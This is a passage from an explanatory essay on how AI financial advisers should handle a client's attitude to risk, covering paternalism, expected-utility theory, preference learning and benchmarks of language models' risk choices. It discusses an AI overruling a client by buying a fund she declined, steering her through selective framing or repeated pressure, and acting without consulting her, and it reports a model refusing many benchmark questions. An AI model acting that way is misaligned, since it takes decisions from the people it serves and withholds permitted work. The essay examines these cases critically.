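Concern for her welfare can be a reason not to adopt her risk attitude. She may be giving up an average of 3,000 dollars a year because of an attitude she has never examined. Experiments have produced different estimates of how many people regard their violations of expected utility as mistakes, so she might thank an AI that ignored her attitude. But the stock fund isn't clearly better for her, because although it pays more on average, half the time it leaves her with 8,000 dollars a year less than the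 safe fund. Her outcome utility measures how bad that would be, but it doesn't determine how much risk of it she should accept for the chance of 34,000.

Buying the stock fund against her wishes would be paternalistic, because it would interfere with her choice, without her consent, for her own good. Thoma notes that a decision made for someone is paternalistic only if it was properly theirs to make. The pension is hers, but the owner of a self-driving car has no similar claim to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear.

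She may also have a view about her own caution. If she says she wishes she were bolder, that gives the AI a better reason to depart from her habits than any theory of rationality could. The AI should still ask what she means, because she might want to be bolder in small decisions but not with her pension.

The person's consent cannot cover harm to others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates to be late. The car's attitude to risk matches the passenger's, but it should still obey the limit. Less obvious harm can come from many AIs acting alike. If many bold trading agents push up prices, cautious people may have to take risks they dislike to keep up.

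Limits on what an AI will do are therefore well justified when they protect other people, and less so when they protect only the user. A limit of the second kind may be justified for the fourth fund, which has a 90 percent chance of leaving someone on 5,000 dollars a year. Even then, a useful guide is the position of a human adviser, who can refuse to put a client's whole savings into cryptocurrency but cannot stop the client from doing it alone, and should not quietly buy something else instead.

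### Does an AI have to maximize expected utility?

One reason to prefer the stock fund is the belief that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, so an AI that did anything else would be badly built. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject this belief in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that rationality does not require complete preferences, since someone who cannot rank some options can avoid the usual money pumps by never accepting an offer she likes less than one she has already turned down. They add that for many utility functions no computer could find the best choices in a reasonable time. They also argue that you can predict little about an agent's behaviour from the theory, since some utility function fits even a machine that does nothing, and that the theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth having.

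They would rather build AI systems that are consistent within one task but have no preference between tasks. A system that added up its successes across all tasks would have a reason to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They think a general assistant should follow the standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on, instead of satisfying one person's preferences as fully as possible.

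The best reply is that much of this is right but settles little about risk. The woman ranks A above B and D above C, so her preferences have no gap, but they violate independence. A rule for avoiding money pumps that exploit gaps does not defend that violation. An AI held to the standard of a good assistant also needs some method for comparing funds. Expected utility has practical advantages here, since an AI that uses it never avoids free information and can value her finances one part at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept a single numerical score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip.

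Expected utility theory can also be useful as an idealization. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when people should delegate to AI systems whose values differ from theirs. It assumes that both sides maximize expected utility, acknowledges that this rarely holds in practice, and argues that the results can still guide decisions about trust.

These are good reasons to use expected utility for the AI's routine calculations, and for any client who has no settled attitude to risk and asks for a consistent plan. But the convenience of the method doesn't give the AI authority to put a client's pension in the stock fund after she has considered it and said no.

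### Informing her and overruling her

An AI that thinks she is too cautious can tell her so. It can show her that 100 small gambles taken together almost never lose money, or that inflation will reduce the value of a fund she considers safe. This informs her and leaves the decision with her. If the AI buys the stock fund because she *would* agree if she understood, it overrules her based on a prediction it could have tested by explaining the facts to her.

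The line is harder to see when the AI controls the explanation. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI advice to managers, warns that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while the managers still sign off every decision. The three pension funds show how easily this could happen:

| What the AI shows her | Safe | Mixed | Stock | Looks best |
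|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income | 20,000 | 21,500 | 23,000 | stock |
| Lowest yearly income | 20,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | safe |

Both rows are true, but many people shown only one would probably decide based on it. The AI should show her both, along with the best case and the chance of each. It should also say which options it left out and why, since she cannot object to a limit she doesn't know about.

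People seem to want this division of labour. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in everyday life and work. Their willingness to delegate varied greatly by task, but in written answers they tended to accept an AI doing much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. The survey did not cover whose attitude to risk the AI should use.

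An AI that brought up the stock fund every week until she gave in would wear her down without telling her anything new. It should explain the choice, record her answer, and bring the choice up again when her circumstances or the funds change. If she has seen the 12,000 and the 34,000 and still wants the safe fund, the AI should buy it.

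## What AI systems learn about risk attitudes and how they choose

To follow the woman's attitude to risk, an AI first has to learn it, usually from her past choices. If the AI assumes that she maximizes expected utility, its model may fit every choice it has seen and still lead it to buy her the wrong pension.

### Two attitudes that look the same

Suppose again that her outcome utility is the number of dollars and that she gives a probability p the weight p². She values a chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, at p²x dollars. Suppose also that a man maximizes expected utility, and his utility is the square root of the dollar amount. The same gamble has an expected utility of p√x for him, which equals his utility from p²x dollars for certain. They therefore make the same choice between any two gambles of this kind, and between any such gamble and a sure sum.

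They differ once the worst result is better than nothing. The table gives their certainty equivalents in dollars.

| Gamble | The woman (squared weights) | The man (square-root utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 25 | 25 |
| 80% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 64 | 64 |
| Even chance of 100 or 200 | 125 | 146 |
| Mixed fund: even chance of 18,000 or 25,000 a year | 19,750 | 21,357 |
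| Stock fund: even chance of 12,000 or 34,000 a year | 17,500 | 21,600 |

An AI that assumes expected utility and has only seen her choose among gambles with one prize will conclude that she has the man's utility function. It will then buy her the stock fund, although she would prefer the safe fund's 20,000 dollars.

Watching her choose among more gambles with one prize won't correct this. Under rank-dependent utility, such a gamble is worth w(p) × u(x), and raising both w and u to the same power leaves her ranking of these gambles unchanged. The common ratio problems contain only sure sums and gambles with one prize, so her answers can show that she violates expected utility, but not how quickly her utility flattens. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights and a utility of x^0.88 would answer them exactly like someone with the square roots of those weights and a utility of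 x^0.44.

The AI therefore has to see choices in which at least two different prizes are better than nothing. It could offer her 135 dollars for certain or an even chance of 100 or 200. She would take the 135 dollars, and the man would take the gamble.

Wakker and Deneffe's coin-toss questions can also measure utility. The woman would want 160 dollars on heads instead of 100 to make up for losing 20 dollars on tails, and then 220 instead of 160 for the same loss. The equal steps show that her utility is a straight line. The man would want about 209 and then 359. Once the AI has her utility, it needs gambles at several probabilities to find her weights.

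The AI that mistook her for the man would still choose perfectly for her among gambles with one prize, so she could safely let it make those choices. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* draws a similar distinction for people and AIs that both maximize expected utility. It proves that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, but delegating one kind of decision may not.

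### Learning from people who are not risk-neutral

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. According to *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), the usual assumption is that people minimize the expected value of some cost, which makes them risk-neutral about that cost. The paper's method instead infers both a driver's costs and a risk measure, which can range from risk neutrality to considering only the worst case. This matched people's driving more closely than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

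Squared weights are in that range, but a preference for long shots is not, so the method would infer the wrong risk attitude for someone who buys lottery tickets. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) allows more kinds of attitudes, including loss aversion, and infers them from demonstrations.

More flexible models have more parameters, and observed choices may not be enough to estimate each one separately. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, fitted a form of prospect theory to choices by people and by language models. They point out that when every outcome is a loss, loss aversion can't be distinguished from decisiveness, meaning how reliably someone picks the option they value more. Doubling the weight on losses doubles the difference in value between any two options, which has the same effect on choices as doubling decisiveness. To measure loss aversion,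 an AI also has to see choices that involve gains.

An AI also has to learn each person's attitude separately. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested people's choices against expected utility and its rivals, with known and unknown odds. The choices were equally consistent with expected utility in both cases, but there was more for the rival theories to explain when the odds were unknown. How well each theory fitted varied considerably from person to person.

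### Leaving independence to the data

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that an AI should infer from the data whether a person's preferences satisfy independence. The AI learns a single function that gives a number to each option as a whole. Savage's theory would require that number to be a sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities. Without that requirement, the function can rank A above B and D above C. If the person obeys Savage's axioms, the AI can learn that too.

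They also show what can go wrong when the AI assumes too much, using a game in which it can either act or let the person decide. If the AI is certain of her utility and believes she sometimes chooses at random, letting her decide is never its best option. Suppose the AI is sure that Allais's gamble B is worth 1.09 to her and the certain million, A, is worth 1, and it expects her to pick B 60 percent of the time. Letting her choose is then worth 0.6 × 1.09 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.054, which is less than 1.09, so the AI takes B without asking.

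Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person will look error-prone in this way if she has to choose between options she cannot compare. The same seems true of a woman who takes A and D. An AI that assumes expected utility can explain her choices only as error, and the more error it attributes to her, the less reason it has to consult her.

Learning one number per option has drawbacks, however. Her choices fix only the order of those numbers, so the AI does not learn a cardinal utility for outcomes. The numbers also combine her beliefs with her tastes, so an AI that has counted the balls in Ellsberg's urn could not simply replace her probabilities with its own. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover cases where the AI and the person have different beliefs.

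The AI also needs data that can show whether a person maximizes expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki showed that choices over prizes that never recur will fit expected utility whatever the person prefers, and most financial records are of this kind. It is more practical to fit rank-dependent utility, which includes expected utility as a special case, and to ask the person questions whose answers can distinguish the two.

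### What a reward cannot express

Even if the AI has learned her utility and her weights correctly, its designers may be unable to give it her goal in the usual form. In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards for what happens and learns to maximize their expected sum. Each possible course of events has one total reward, and the system averages these totals according to their probabilities. If a fair coin decides between two plans, the expected total must therefore be exactly halfway between the expected totals of the two plans.

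With squared weights, a coin toss between two options that are each worth 0.25 to the woman can be worth only about 0.19 to her. No reward that depends only on what she ends up with can reproduce this, because if each option scores 0.25, the toss must too. Spreading the reward over many steps doesn't help, because the rewards still add up to one total for each course of events. For the same reason, no such reward can make a system choose both A and D.

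The designers can avoid this problem by rewarding the choice instead of the result. They could give the system a reward of 1 for picking A and 0.9901 for picking B. But they would have to calculate the rank-dependent value of every option beforehand, so the reward would add nothing to that calculation.

Another solution is to change how the system learns. An ordinary learner keeps an estimate of what an option is worth and moves it a little towards each new result, so the estimate settles near the average. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a curved function to the gap between the result and the estimate before each adjustment. With suitable functions, their learners showed different attitudes to gains and losses, and they distorted probabilities much as prospect theory predicts. The method also fitted people's behaviour in an investment task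 better than ordinary learning did.

In a simple version, the learner becomes cautious because a shortfall moves its estimate three times as far as an equal surplus does. For a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing, the estimate settles at 25 dollars, where a surplus of 75 balances three times a shortfall of 25. The woman also values the toss at 25 dollars. But for a 90 percent chance of 100 dollars, the learner's estimate settles at 75 dollars, while she values the gamble at 81. The learner follows Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, with β = 2, rather than the theory that describes her preferences.

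Such a learner is cautious at every step of a long task, which can make it far too cautious about the total. A system could instead estimate the whole distribution of her final wealth and apply her weights to that. It would then have to decide what to do when her preferred plan changes partway through.

### Showing an AI or telling it

A language model can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting what she would choose, without representing her goal as a reward. Ellis and Huang tested how well this works using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They gave one copy a person's 13 choices and another copy the person's written instructions, and each copy had to predict the person's choices in 13 similar problems. The 267 participants spent at least a minute on their instructions, with their earlier choices still in view. They could earn money from the AI's picks as well as from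 their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

| Basis for the prediction | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

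Knowing a person's choices made the model's predictions about nine percentage points more accurate than without them. A conventional expected-utility model, with one number for the person's caution and an allowance for error, did just as well, and prospect theory gave similar results.

This is weak evidence that the participants obeyed expected utility. Only six of the 13 later problems were designed to produce Allais-type reversals, and in those the safer option paid with a probability of at most 95 percent, so nobody could choose a sure payoff. A theory that explains the appeal of a sure million therefore has little chance to outperform expected utility on this test. Its extra parameters are also hard to estimate from only 13 choices.

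Ellis and Huang counted how often each person's first 13 choices showed a common ratio or common consequence effect, in either direction, out of a possible four. A quarter of the participants showed none. For them, predictions from choices and from instructions were about equally accurate, at roughly 78 and 77 percent. For people who showed all four, the fitted figures fall to about 68 and 61 percent. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Some of them may instead have been careless. Someone who picked at random would show two of the four effects on average, would be hard to predict, and might not write careful instructions.

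People's instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. The woman could ask an AI to draft a description of her attitude from her choices and then correct the draft, although Ellis and Huang did not test this approach.

Choices produced the more accurate copy for 46 percent of participants and instructions did for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Among participants without a tie, 56 percent handed their decisions to the more accurate copy, which is not reliably better than chance.

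When the two kinds of information conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. If the woman writes that she wants the highest average return but has always taken the certain sum, assistants built on different models could use the same information about her and buy different funds.

### How language models choose by default

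When an AI knows little about a person, its own habits matter more, and these have changed quickly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on classic questions from psychology, including some from Ellsberg and from Kahneman and Tversky. Among these models, the larger and newer ones answered questions about preferences more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four of them. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made only a modest difference.

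Later models that reason at length before answering behave differently. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles. Among the leading models, those built for reasoning made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Versions of the same open model with and without training in mathematical reasoning fell into different groups, which suggests that this training is a main cause of the difference.

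Maximizing average payoff is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which the second 10,000 dollars of a pension is worth exactly as much as the first. That assumption may be wrong even for a principal who satisfies every axiom of expected utility.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. For one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, the fitted probability weights almost matched the stated probabilities. But the paper fitted those weights to gambles with a single prize, which cannot by themselves separate probability weights from utility. An overall score for obeying the axioms also doesn't show how a model would answer Allais's two problems.

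The same model nearly always chose a known even chance over a bet on an unknown mix. This resembles Ellsberg's pattern but does not establish it, since a model that assigned the winning colour a probability below one half would choose the same way. To rule that out, an experimenter would also have to offer the bet on the other colour.

Tak and colleagues also found that a model told to adopt an attitude can adopt it too strongly. When they told a model to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled. If a client tells her AI adviser that she is "a bit nervous" about her pension, it may refuse every risk.

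The results of other studies differ in the details. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as likelier than they were and unlikely ones as less likely. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models that simulated people's lottery choices were more cautious than the people themselves. The studies used different models and tasks, so one study's estimate of a model's attitude may not apply to another model or kind of decision.

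### The 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. In its basic task, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The sure number is raised from 5 to 15 to find where the model switches from the gamble to the sure tokens. A risk-neutral model that gambles against 9 tokens and takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5, and a lower score means more caution. OpenAI's full-sized models have moved steadily towards neutrality: GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

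Older models could usually work out the average too, but they more often set it aside because of the circumstances. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that ignored the circumstances entirely rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This is not purely an improvement for someone with a settled attitude to risk, because a model that ignores the circumstances may also ignore what they imply about her.

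Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person, the model had to estimate that person's preferences without knowing anything about them.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
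| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. GPT-5.6 Sol did not distinguish between them. A person's pension could therefore depend on which company's model her adviser uses.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. It was strongly cautious in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, it had to choose between two funds for teachers' pensions, one with a certain return and one equally likely to return 12 or 2 percent a year. It calculated that the second fund had the higher average return but rejected it, arguing that a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them. Expected utility could represent that reason, since it concerns how much the teachers would gain or lose from each outcome. The model also cited its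 duty to people who had not agreed to the risk.

Opus 5 is also less predictable. Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is substantially more stable than the other models, but their own figures show the opposite. They measure instability by how much a model's switching point varies when they repeat the question. Opus 5 scored 0.312, and none of the other three models in that comparison scored above 0.04. Its switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens when they showed it the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. The researchers left its successor, Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused so many of the questions. It refused one of them 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

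In another test, all four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose, while two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about gambles worth 10 dollars on average, but at 10 million dollars it would give up about 8 percent of the average payoff to avoid the risk. A client who tried out an AI with a small account could therefore find it more cautious once she handed over her savings.

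Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that all the gambles in the benchmark had even odds, so it cannot show how a model's weights change with probability. It also cannot separate weights from utility. Opus 5's score of 7.98 for a person would fit equally well with a model that values every token equally and gives an even chance a weight of 0.40, or with one that maximizes expected utility with a utility of about x^0.75. A model that is exactly neutral at even odds could still give a 10 percent chance far too much weight, and so put a pension into a fund that will probably pay 5,000 dollars a year.
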